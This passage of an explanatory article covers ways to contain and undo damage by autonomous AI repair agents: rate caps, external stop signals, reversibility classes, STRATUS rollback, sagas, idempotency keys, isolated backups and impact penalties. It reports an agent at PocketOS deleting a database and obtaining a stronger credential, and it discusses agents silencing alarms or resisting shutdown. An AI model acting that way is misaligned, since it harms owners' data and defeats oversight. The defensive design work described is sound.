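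In one trial release at Netflix, the test detected a drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. In another, it detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have needed at least 30 minutes in both cases. These two successes show what is possible with the traffic of a very large service. A smaller company would wait longer, as Netflix does for rarely used devices. Spinnaker's suggested starting point for an ordinary canary comparison is three hours.

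Forecasting might allow an experiment to stop earlier. *Minimizing blast radius of chaos engineering experiments via steady-state metrics forecasting*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, describes a system that ends an experiment when it predicts that a user-satisfaction score will cross a threshold. However, a wrong forecast can end a harmless experiment.

### The S3 outage, rate caps and capacity floors

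On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer was investigating a slow billing process in S3, the storage service that many websites and other Amazon products rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that the engineer was authorised and followed an established playbook. The engineer ran a command meant to remove a small number of servers, but one input was wrong and the command removed many more.

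Some of those servers held the index that records where every file in the region is, and others allocated space for new files. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 a.m., S3 began answering some requests again at 12:26 p.m., and it was back to normal at 1:54 p.m.

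AWS concluded that its tool had allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly. It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a system below its minimum required capacity.

AWS doesn't publish the numbers, so suppose a system has 1,000 servers and needs 700. An engineer means to remove 5 but types 500. If removals are capped at ten servers a minute, the system has lost 50 after five minutes, so someone has time to notice. If nobody does, a minimum of 700 servers stops the removal after half an hour. This minimum works without an alarm or anyone watching, but someone has to set it correctly, and a number that is enough on a quiet night may be far too low at midday.

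The outage also supports the case for chaos engineering. AWS had designed S3 to lose a lot of capacity with little effect on customers, but it had little recent experience restarting the index at its current size.

### Caps, stages and stop signals for agents

An agent can make the same mistake as the S3 engineer, and it can issue many more commands in an hour, so a cap on each action is not enough. An agent limited to two servers per action can still change 720 in an hour if it acts every ten seconds. It also needs an hourly cap, which the cloud platform should enforce. AWS offers a version of the per-action cap in FIS, where customers can limit an experiment to a fixed number or percentage of the matching resources.

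Counting resources treats them all as equally important, though. A cap of one resource per action would have allowed the PocketOS agent to delete the company's database. Databases, credentials and access policies need their own rules, and caps are more useful for large groups of interchangeable machines.

Suppose an agent wants to apply a new memory setting to 200 web servers, which means restarting each one. The site needs at least 160 running, and the agent may change up to 60 an hour. It could proceed as follows:

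1. It changes two servers. A separate program restarts two others with the old setting and compares the pairs.
2. If they perform equally well, the agent changes ten more.
3. It then changes up to 40 at a time, the most that the floor allows, and waits for a comparison after each group.

The last servers get the setting in the fourth hour. If the setting crashes every server that uses it, the site loses two servers. Four hours is too long for an urgent security fix, so a person should be able to raise the hourly cap.

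The comparison with unchanged servers matters because an agent may otherwise judge its work by whether the alert went away. Google warns against comparing a system before and after a change, because time is one of the biggest causes of differences. An agent that restarts a service at 6 p.m. may see errors fall because people have stopped work for the day.

Only one agent should be able to change a system at a time. Suppose a service needs at least 160 servers, and two agents both see 180 running. If each takes 20 out of service, only 140 remain, although either removal alone would have left 160. The platform can prevent this with a lock that an agent must hold while it works and that expires if the agent crashes. Google recommends running only one canary at a time because overlapping changes make it hard to tell which one caused a problem.

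The stop signal has to be outside the agent's control, so the agent should not be able to silence the alarm, change its threshold or obtain a new credential after a stop. FIS's safety lever is a useful model, but it affects only FIS experiments. An owner could route all of the agent's write requests through a gateway that refuses them once a person or an alarm triggers the stop. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, because the cloud provider may still be carrying out commands it has already accepted.

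Monitoring and stop controls should also run on systems that the agent can't break. During the S3 outage, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard for two hours, because the dashboard's controls depended on S3.

Other rules transfer easily to agents. After an automatic stop, the agent should not try the action again until a person has reviewed it, as with Monocle. An owner could also withdraw an agent's write access when the service has used up its error budget. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes this policy for human developers, who then stop making changes except for urgent security work and fixes for the cause of the errors.

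Language models are also beginning to run chaos experiments. *ChaosEater* (2025) automates the whole process and prompts the model to define the steady state as a measurable output, such as an error rate. One sample instruction requires the experiment to finish within a minute. On a live system, the fault-injection tool should enforce that limit too.

Chaos engineers choose a calm moment and a system they expect to survive, whereas a repair agent usually starts work when something is already failing. An abort condition of 5% errors is useless if the error rate is 20% before the agent does anything. In that case, it is better to abort when the changed servers do worse than the unchanged ones. The evidence from Netflix and AWS concerns faults that engineers designed in advance, so it doesn't measure how well the same limits contain commands that an agent generates as it works.

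### Deletions that finish first

Most faults in a ChAP experiment are simulated. The bookmarks service keeps working throughout, and ChAP ends the fault by no longer labeling requests. An agent's commands, however, change the real system, and those changes remain after the agent stops.

This matters most for deletion. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, while Netflix's sequential test needed 11.08 seconds to detect a severe fault, even with far more traffic. No monitoring system could have stopped that deletion partway. FIS can monitor its alarms for a set period after an instantaneous action, but AWS notes that nobody can recover a server that an experiment has terminated. The alarm can only prevent further deletions. If an agent sets out to delete 50 volumes at one a minute and the stop takes 70 seconds, the owner loses two volumes.

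Limiting exposure is also hard when all customers share one database, because an agent can't delete it for only 1% of them. The owner can divide the data beforehand. If 20 separate databases each hold 5% of the customers, an agent whose credential works on only one can harm at most 5%. AWS had already been dividing S3 into smaller units like these, which it calls cells, and after the outage it moved up the work of dividing the index.

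### Harm outside the exposed group

The limits on exposure assume that harm stays within the chosen group. The O'Reilly book reports that some of its authors' experiments reached more users than intended, because one failure set off others, and that they had to make emergency stops. Groups that look separate often share a database, a network or a cache. If an agent's new setting makes 1% of web servers send ten times as many database queries, total queries rise by 9%. If the database is already near capacity, this could slow the site down for everyone.

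Comparing a canary group with a control group may completely miss a problem that affects both. The canary analysis service that Google's engineers describe in ACM Queue (2018) tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy, so the canary passes if both slow down equally. Google therefore recommends also checking the service's overall reliability targets. An agent needs two stopping conditions, one for its own group and one for the whole service.

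Safety tools can also become shared dependencies. Netflix built its fault-injection code into a library that all its applications use, and Hochstein shows an error log from the code that decides whether to inject a fault. He concludes that safety adds complexity and that such code needs very good tests. The same applies to a gateway that handles every agent's write requests, since a bug there could block urgent repairs across the company.

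### Harm that comes later

An abort condition works only while a person or program is monitoring the system. Google points out that some jobs, such as video encoding, take much longer than a web request, and that a trial has to last at least as long as one complete job. Some faults also appear only under heavy load. An agent that changes a setting at 3 a.m. and watches for ten minutes learns little about how the system will behave under midday traffic.

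Other changes do no visible harm for months. If an agent shortens the time that a company keeps backups from 30 days to one, every request still succeeds and no steady-state metric moves, so the company discovers the problem only when it needs a backup from last week. An owner has to protect such settings or require approval to change them, because expanding a change gradually and stopping it automatically when metrics move will not catch the problem.

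### Changes that a stop leaves half finished

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause an outage. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that an application uses to reach its database. It changes the password in the database, but an unrelated alarm stops it before it updates the application. The application still has the old password, so all its logins to the database fail.

FIS deals with this by attaching a reversal, called a post action, to each action that supports one. For example, an experiment that shuts down servers can restart them after two minutes. AWS's *Stop an experiment* explains that when someone stops an experiment early, FIS first completes any post actions that haven't run. FIS also makes some changes expire. When it shifts traffic away from a group of data centres, each shift expires after one minute, so that FIS can reverse it quickly after a network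 outage or another unexpected event. An agent could use the same method for traffic shifts and rate limits, renewing them for as long as it needs them.

An agent that makes up its commands as it goes has no prepared way to undo each one. It is safer to arrange the steps so that the system still works after each one. In the password example, the agent would create a second database login, switch the application to it, check that it works, and only then remove the old login. If the agent stopped at any point, the application could still reach its database. When the steps can't be arranged this way, somebody has to restore the system after a stop.

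## Undoing what an agent has done

When an agent stops, the changes it has already made stay in place. Someone can then restore a recorded state, compensate for an effect that restoring the state can't undo, or accept that the effect is permanent.

### Restoring, compensating and accepting

Suppose an agent working for a hotel-booking website changes a server setting, cancels a guest's reservation by mistake and emails a customer list to the wrong company. An engineer can restore the setting exactly if somebody saved the old value. The reservation is harder to restore, because another guest may have taken the room within minutes, but staff can book a similar room nearby and pay the difference. Once the other company has read the customer list, the disclosure is permanent, though staff can still warn customers and replace any passwords on the list. A payment to someone who won't return it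 is also permanent.

Cleaning up after an agent does not always undo the harm. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) have agents respond to their own incidents under written rules, and they report success rates above 90% on three types of agent. Under one rule, an agent that copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder must delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed. This restores the folder, but if somebody opened the copy before it was deleted, the information has still leaked and the owner has to respond to the leak.

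Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that returning an agent to a checkpoint restores its earlier memory but doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the bookings it has made. The agent may then repeat a payment because it no longer remembers the first one.

### Reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions into five classes before they run. The policies in the table come from the paper, and the examples are illustrations.

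| Class | When it applies | Example | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a log | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
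| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Publishing customer records | Never act alone |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if somebody recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log of old settings meets the first condition, but the agent still can't restore those settings if it lacks permission to change them.

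An action takes the class of its most serious effect, and an action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. An owner can move some edits down to R1 by saving a copy first. If the copy fails, the edit keeps its original class.

The scheme is strict for repair work because R3 includes any change to a service's availability. An agent would have to ask before each restart, even during an outage. GuardedAct also gives restarts a low reversibility score, but it lets them run when the estimated damage is small enough. An owner who uses the classes for repairs probably needs a similar exception.

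Reversibility is also different from severity because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for automated repair, makes the same distinction. It treats adding servers as reversible because removing the same number exactly undoes it. Moving traffic away from a machine needs a planned step to bring the traffic back. The design blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them separately.

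Assigning the classes is harder than defining them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 115 of them R4. Sufi then used AI suggestions to rate 148 of the tools. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. The right class can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, text in a plain form came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. An owner therefore has to test recovery on the system where the agent will work.

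### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built around restoration, that uses language-model agents to repair services running on Kubernetes. Two agents detect and diagnose faults and have read-only access. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them if they fail.

The design starts with a measure of how bad the system's state is:

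μ(s) = w₁ × |A| + w₂ × |V| + w₃ × |L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts in state s, |V| is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers about service performance), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The operator chooses a positive weight for each count. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with five alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. If the whole system is down, its severity is infinite.

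Chen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system. A lock enforces this among the agents in STRATUS.
- Undoing a repair returns the system exactly to its recorded state.
- A repair plan contains at most 20 commands.

Each plan then runs as a transaction, a group of commands that the system keeps or undoes together:

1. The repair agent records the current state as a checkpoint.
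2. It runs the commands in order.
3. It compares the severity afterwards with the severity at the checkpoint. If the severity is the same or lower, it commits, which means it keeps the changes. If the severity is higher or the system has crashed, it aborts and the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. It means that severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the fault, except possibly during a running transaction.

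The proof is by induction. The first visible state has severity b, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose the current visible state has severity at most b. If an agent only reads, the state doesn't change. If a transaction commits, the new severity is no higher than the old one. If a transaction aborts, the undo agent restores the old state. In each case, the next visible state also has severity at most b, so the claim holds for every visible state.

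Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these plans:

| Plan | Severity before, during and after the commands | Decision | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 12 → 9 |
| Install a new version | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 15 → 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 → 15 |

Both successful repairs made things worse at first. Installing the new version required shutting down every copy of the program, changing it and starting three copies again. A rule that aborted at the first rise in severity would have prevented both repairs.

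To undo a plan, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which software removes the newest entry first. Before each change, it adds an entry with the command and the resource's previous state. If an agent changes a program from version A to B and then to C, the stack holds A with B on top. Applying the newest entry first restores B and then A, while the opposite order would leave the program on B.

Kubernetes makes an agent's changes easier to undo because engineers describe the state they want and the platform works towards it. The undo agent can resubmit the old description instead of working out how to reverse each command.

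Deletion needs different treatment, since a description of a file can't bring back its contents. When an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead, and undoing the action moves it back. STRATUS rejects destructive actions that it can't make recoverable. An owner could do the same for databases by having "delete" disconnect a database and keep it for a month. This takes up storage, and it isn't suitable when the law requires the owner to erase the data.

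### How much the undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 13 simulated faults from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for repair agents. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired nine (69.2%). It repaired three (23.1%) when it could retry but not undo, and two (15.4%) when it couldn't retry. Retrying therefore helped little when the previous attempt's changes were still in place.

This is fairly good evidence that undo helped on these faults, but there were only 13, so each one accounts for 7.7 percentage points of the success rate. The results also depended on the setting that controls randomness in the model's output, and raising it slightly lowered the success rate from 69.2% to 51.3%.

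Undo made no difference on a second benchmark, ITBench, where STRATUS repaired half of 18 faults with or without it. Restarting the failed programs cleared eight of them, because the benchmark's faults didn't survive a restart. Failed attempts there left little lasting damage to undo.

The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Current models would probably repair more faults on the first attempt and so need undo less often. They would still sometimes fail, and the experiment can't show how much undo would help them.

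Chen and colleagues based the 20-command limit on how well the agents performed. They tried limits from 3 to 30 steps and found little improvement beyond 15. A limit chosen for safety would depend on how much harm 20 commands can do, which varies greatly between systems.

### What users experience during a repair

The guarantee covers the states that other agents see between transactions, but customers use the system during transactions too. When the agent installed the faulty version, severity rose to 24 and then 30 before the undo agent returned it to 15. The rule allows a plan to take the whole system down, as long as the undo then works.

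The harm can last for minutes. STRATUS took about 17.5 seconds a step on AIOpsLab, so a plan of 20 commands would take nearly six minutes. If the service were down throughout, that would use about 14% of the monthly error budget for a 99.9% target. STRATUS can retry up to nine times, and more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems took at least five retries. Each retry may disrupt customers again without ever raising the visible severity.

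An owner could add a severity ceiling that stops a transaction partway. In the examples, a ceiling of 23 would have stopped the faulty installation when it reached 24 and allowed the good one, which peaked at 22. A ceiling of 20 would have stopped the good one too. An operator has to choose the ceiling before knowing how severe a successful repair will become, so past repairs of the same kind are probably the best guide.

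The severity measure also covers only what the owner monitors. Suppose a repair stops a website from saving invoices, and no alert covers invoices. Severity stays at 15, so the agent commits the change. The choice of measurement mattered in one of the AIOpsLab faults, where every container (a packaged copy of a program) looked healthy but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS found the problem because it also sent requests to the application.

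A weighted sum can also hide harm. With weights of 1 for alerts and 2 for violations, a repair that clears five alerts but causes two violations lowers severity by one, so the agent keeps it. An owner who never wants to break a promise to customers needs a separate rule against repairs that cause violations.

Finally, the proof assumes a perfect undo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to achieve when an application has its own state or interacts with outside systems. If a program keeps shopping baskets in memory and the agent shuts it down, restoring the old configuration brings the program back with empty baskets. If the program sent emails during the transaction, the undo agent can't recall them.

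### When other people are changing the system

The lock in STRATUS controls its own agents, but engineers, automatic scaling software and customers also change a live system. A disk might fail while an agent is only reading, and severity would then rise above b even though the agent had changed nothing.

These outside changes can also cause the commit rule to give the wrong result. Suppose an agent's repair adds 4 to severity while an engineer fixes a separate problem that was adding 6. Severity falls by 2, so the agent keeps its harmful change. Comparing changed servers with unchanged ones, as chaos engineers do, would reduce this error.

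Restoring an old state can destroy newer work. If an agent damages a booking database at 2 p.m. and someone restores the 1:59 p.m. copy at 3 p.m., the bookings made in between disappear. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

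Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe another way to keep work done after a mistake. They built an email server that logs what users do. After a mistake, an operator returns the server to an earlier state, makes repairs and replays the users' later actions. The software also compensates for differences that users might notice, such as a message that has changed since they read it. Logging added little overhead, and one disk could hold days or weeks of logs. This works well for email because users take a limited range of actions. It would be much harder for a cloud platform on which every customer runs different programs.

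When several agents share a system, *CoAgent* (2026) coordinates them by giving them a fixed order and letting each change take effect immediately. If an agent earlier in the order makes a change late, the software undoes any conflicting changes by later agents, makes the late change and then reapplies the others. It delays any change that can't be undone until all the earlier agents have finished. Every change must go through registered tools, so the method can't account for an engineer who edits a setting by hand.

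### Compensation and sagas

Software has long needed to back out of jobs that it can't simply reverse. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting database transactions that run long enough to delay shorter ones into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between these steps. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already done.

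In the usual example, an agent books a flight and a hotel for a trip but then can't get a car, so it has to cancel the hotel and the flight, perhaps paying a fee for each. Programs normally compensate for completed steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a network and puts a server on it, it has to remove the server before it can delete the network.

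An ordinary saga lists its steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses them as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore logs each action as the agent takes it. If an action fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If the action still can't be completed, RAC goes back through the log and runs the compensation for each action. Developers can specify these compensations, such as cancelling a flight to undo a booking. Otherwise, a language model has to work them out.

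In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The correct response was to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, which plans a whole job and its compensations in advance, succeeded in one, and ordinary agents never did. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it.

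Compensating actions can do damage themselves, because each one changes the real system. In a test with a permanently broken machine and no limit on retries, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. On a live system, each of those could have done further damage, so compensations need the same caps as other actions.

RAC also has a dangerous default. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The tools without compensations are likely to include those whose effects are most harmful, such as tools that send money or publish data. Waghmare and Sufi's default is much safer, because it treats an unknown tool as irreversible until somebody has checked it.

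When work is handed to another company's agent, that agent may not know how to compensate for what it did. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes putting the compensating action in the token that authorises the work. This could help where a compensating action exists, but the paper's opening example is a deposit that nobody can get back. The paper also argues that making most steps easy to undo changes how people and agents treat the steps they can't undo. That seems plausible, because an engineer who has reversed fifty changes with one click each may approve the next without noticing that it sends a payment.

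Holding back an irreversible action is better than compensating for it afterward. In Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, an AI travel agent makes real bookings immediately because it can cancel them. It also writes a confirmation email, but Atomix sends it only after everything else has succeeded. In tests, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have. This result depended on developers correctly marking email as irreversible.

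Atomix also improved recovery from faults. When 30% of tool calls failed, agents using it finished 57% of tasks cleanly, compared with 7% or less for most alternatives, including ordinary sagas. Returning the agent to a checkpoint and replaying its work did about as well, at 53%, but checkpoints can't stop an email from going out. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, so neither figure predicts performance in normal use.

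Software can also hold back changes that would be reversible anyway, which makes them very fast to undo. *Cordon* (2026) discarded an agent's pending file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. But some changes can't wait, such as when an agent repairing a failed service has to apply a fix to find out whether it works.

### Retrying without knowing what happened

Before an agent can undo an action, it has to know whether the action took place. Suppose it asks a payment service to renew a subscription for $1,200. The service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error and tries again, so the customer pays twice.

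*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well agents recover from faults like this. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, and counted only the tasks that the agent could do without the fault, so the score measures recovery rather than general ability. The main test had 12 tasks, including payments, cloud deployments and database changes.

In the main study, two small Llama models normally completed 83.5% of tasks. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of those tasks. Newer models did worse when the surrounding software just repeated failed calls. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1% of cases and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 21.9%. Gemini produced duplicate effects in 65.6% of its runs.

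Those percentages depend on the retry software as well as the models, because the software repeated each failed call up to three times regardless of the error. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Its recovery rate was measured on only 12 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 44%. The results are therefore better evidence against blind retries than for any particular failure rate.

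How the agent should recover depended on when the fault happened. The next table gives the two newer models' combined results on four tasks where Sah and colleagues could test a fault at all three times.

| When the fault happened | Recovery with simple retry | Recovery when the software checked before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
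| After the change, before confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

Checking first made little difference when nothing had changed, but it helped a lot when the change had gone through. In one task, the agent checked and found that a new version of a cloud service was already running, so it could move on to switching traffic. Faults partway through a change were much harder to handle. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked git, and the agent had no way to remove it.

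A service can prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to each intended change. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service doesn't repeat the change. When every service in the benchmark supported these keys, the newer models recovered in 97.2% of cases and caused no duplicates. Originally, only three of the 12 services supported them, and agents with keys recovered in 33.2% of cases. The owner has to check that a provider honours the keys. If it doesn't, software outside the model should look for the change before sending the request again.

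Sah and colleagues didn't test sagas on the benchmark because its tools had no registered compensations. Their results therefore show how often agents finish a job correctly after a fault, but not how well they can undo the steps they have already taken.

### Backups that an agent cannot destroy

A backup is the last resort when undo and compensation fail, so it has to survive whatever the agent does. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data only because their hosting companies happened to hold copies.

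An owner should keep backups under separate credentials, so that the agent's credential cannot delete a backup, overwrite it, shorten its retention period or delete its decryption key. Because an agent may find a stronger credential, as at PocketOS, it is safer to put the backups in a different cloud account and keep that account's passwords off any machine the agent can read. The production system can have permission only to add new copies.

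The copies also need to be stored separately, so that deleting the original doesn't delete them too, as it did with the automatic snapshots at DataTalks.Club. A live replica, a second database that copies every change, protects against a broken machine but not against a mistaken command, because it copies the command's effects within seconds. The owner also has to keep old copies long enough for someone to notice a problem. If an agent corrupts or deletes some records and nobody notices for ten days, a week of backups will contain no intact copy of them.

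The age of the latest backup determines how much data the owner can lose. Suppose a website takes 100 bookings an hour and backs up its database at 2 a.m. If an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the website loses 1,400 bookings. If the website also sends a log of changes to separate storage every five minutes, it loses at most about eight. At PocketOS, the latest available backup was initially three months old.

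Nobody can be sure a backup works until somebody has restored it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends making rollback a tested procedure that covers configuration, software versions and the steps needed to bring a service back. For a database, an engineer can restore the latest copy to an isolated machine, count the records, check the date of the newest one and run the application against it. The machine has to be isolated because the application might resend old emails or payments still in its queue. The engineer should also time the test, since a full restore may take hours.

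After an agent deletes records, it is usually best to restore the backup as a second database beside the live one. Customers may have made new bookings since the deletion, and overwriting the live database with the old copy would erase them. With both databases available, an engineer can copy across the missing records and resolve conflicts by hand, such as two guests who now have the same room.

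## Penalising impact in the agent's objective

An impact penalty lowers the reward for actions that change more, so the less disruptive of two fixes can score higher even if no rule forbids the other. The penalty applies while the agent is choosing what to do, before there is any damage for backups or undo to repair.

### Reward minus impact

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's reward for one step as

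r(s, a) − β × d(x; b)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and x is the state that results. The baseline b is a state to compare x with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference, and the weight β sets its price.

A weighted penalty is more flexible than a ban. With a suitable weight β, a robot won't break a vase to save a moment, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette because the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

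One way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is exactly 1, R is the probability of ever getting to y, however long it takes. In a system without randomness, R is then either 1 or 0.

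The obvious penalty is 1 − R(x; b), but it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent is penalised no more for losing every customer's records than for losing one customer's. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner, where it would get stuck. The agent couldn't exactly reverse either push, so both received the same penalty, and it took the shorter route, which pushed the box into the corner.

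Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state the system could be in:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

The sum covers all states y in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only losses. A box in a corner rules out far more states than a box against one side, so an agent with this penalty took the longer, safer route.

### A website with eight states

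Suppose a website has a web server, a database and a backup. Each is either present or absent, so there are eight possible states. The agent can delete any of them. It can always rebuild the server, but it can restore the database only from the backup, and the backup only from the database. All three are present at the start and stay present in the baseline.

With γ = 1, deleting the server carries no penalty, because the agent can rebuild it and then reach any of the eight states. Deleting only the database also carries no penalty. If the agent deletes both the database and the backup, it can reach only two states, one with the server and one without it. It can no longer reach the other six, so the penalty is 6/8.

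The measure therefore penalises permanent loss but not a temporary outage. A discount γ below 1 partly fixes this. Suppose a deletion takes one minute, rebuilding the server takes ten, copying the database or the backup takes an hour, and γ is 0.99 a minute. Returning to a full set after deleting the database takes 60 minutes, so the reachability of that state falls from 1 to 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. Each of the four states that include a database loses about 0.45. The other four lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.22.

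| Action | States still reachable | Penalty with γ = 1 | Penalty with γ = 0.99 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the server | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Delete the database | 8 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Delete the backup | 8 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Delete the database and the backup | 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

This is enough to change the result in the earlier example of the broken login, where a careful repair was worth 0.951 and replacing the database with an empty one was worth 0.980. Here, an empty database counts as an absent one. Without discounting, the shortcut still scores higher if a backup exists. With discounting and a penalty applied once, the careful repair scores higher for any β above about 0.13.

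The table shows that discounting penalises deleting the backup as much as deleting the database, although only the second takes the site down. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, so that states with a working site count for more. The penalty also depends only on how long recovery takes, so ten minutes without a server is penalised equally at midday and at 3 a.m.

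The penalty also depends on how states are defined. If a state records only whether the database is present, last night's copy counts as equal to the live database, even though it lacks today's bookings. A more detailed description would record that loss as permanent, but it would also create many more states. With 200 servers that are each up or down, there are about 1.6 × 10^60 states, and the exact formula needs the reachability between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this calculation is intractable beyond gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares) and suggest using a sample of representative states.

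### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a short list of other goals the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The sum covers all the auxiliary goals. The agent's reward becomes

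R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward, λ is the weight, and SCALE(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the goals. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are serving web pages, reporting last month's sales and adding a server, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. After the agent deletes the only copy of the database, they are worth 4, 0 and 10. The penalty is 6 + 10 + 0 = 16 and the scale is 30, so the agent loses (16/30)λ ≈ 0.53λ.

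Turner and colleagues drew 30 goals at random in each trial, and found that even five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They argue that this works because most goals depend on the same things, so keeping options open for arbitrary goals tends to keep them open for the right one. This is plausible for a company's database, which nearly every job there depends on, but much less so for one customer's invoice, which few random goals would involve.

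Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. If an agent extends a write credential that is about to expire, it can do more towards almost every goal, so AUP penalises the extension. Relative reachability in its usual form does not, because no state has become harder to reach. Turner and colleagues wanted AUP to penalise such gains so that an agent would have no incentive to avoid being shut down.

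The drawback of AUP is that it penalises the repair itself, because a successful repair makes every goal that depends on the service easier to achieve. The task reward then has to outweigh this penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead penalises only negative effects. For a repair agent, it may be best to penalise only losses and to control credentials separately, on the cloud platform.

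### What to compare the world with

The most natural baseline is the state of the system when the agent started. Suppose an agent begins work at 9 a.m. and a colleague irreversibly converts the database to a new format at 10. The agent is penalised because the system can no longer return to its starting state, even though the agent didn't cause the change. It can avoid the penalty by blocking the conversion. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with a dish of sushi moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. The checkpoint in STRATUS is also a starting-state baseline, so other people's changes can distort its decisions.

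The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The colleague's conversion would have happened anyway, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it. But if the agent repairs a booking service that would otherwise have stayed down, the working service is a deviation from the baseline, and a measure that counts every change penalises it at each step. The agent does best by collecting its reward for the repair and then breaking the service again, which is called offsetting. In the test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke, then put it back on the belt.

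Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline so that an agent would gain nothing by undoing its own repairs. The baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the system's current state. The agent is therefore penalised for a repair only once, when it makes the repair.

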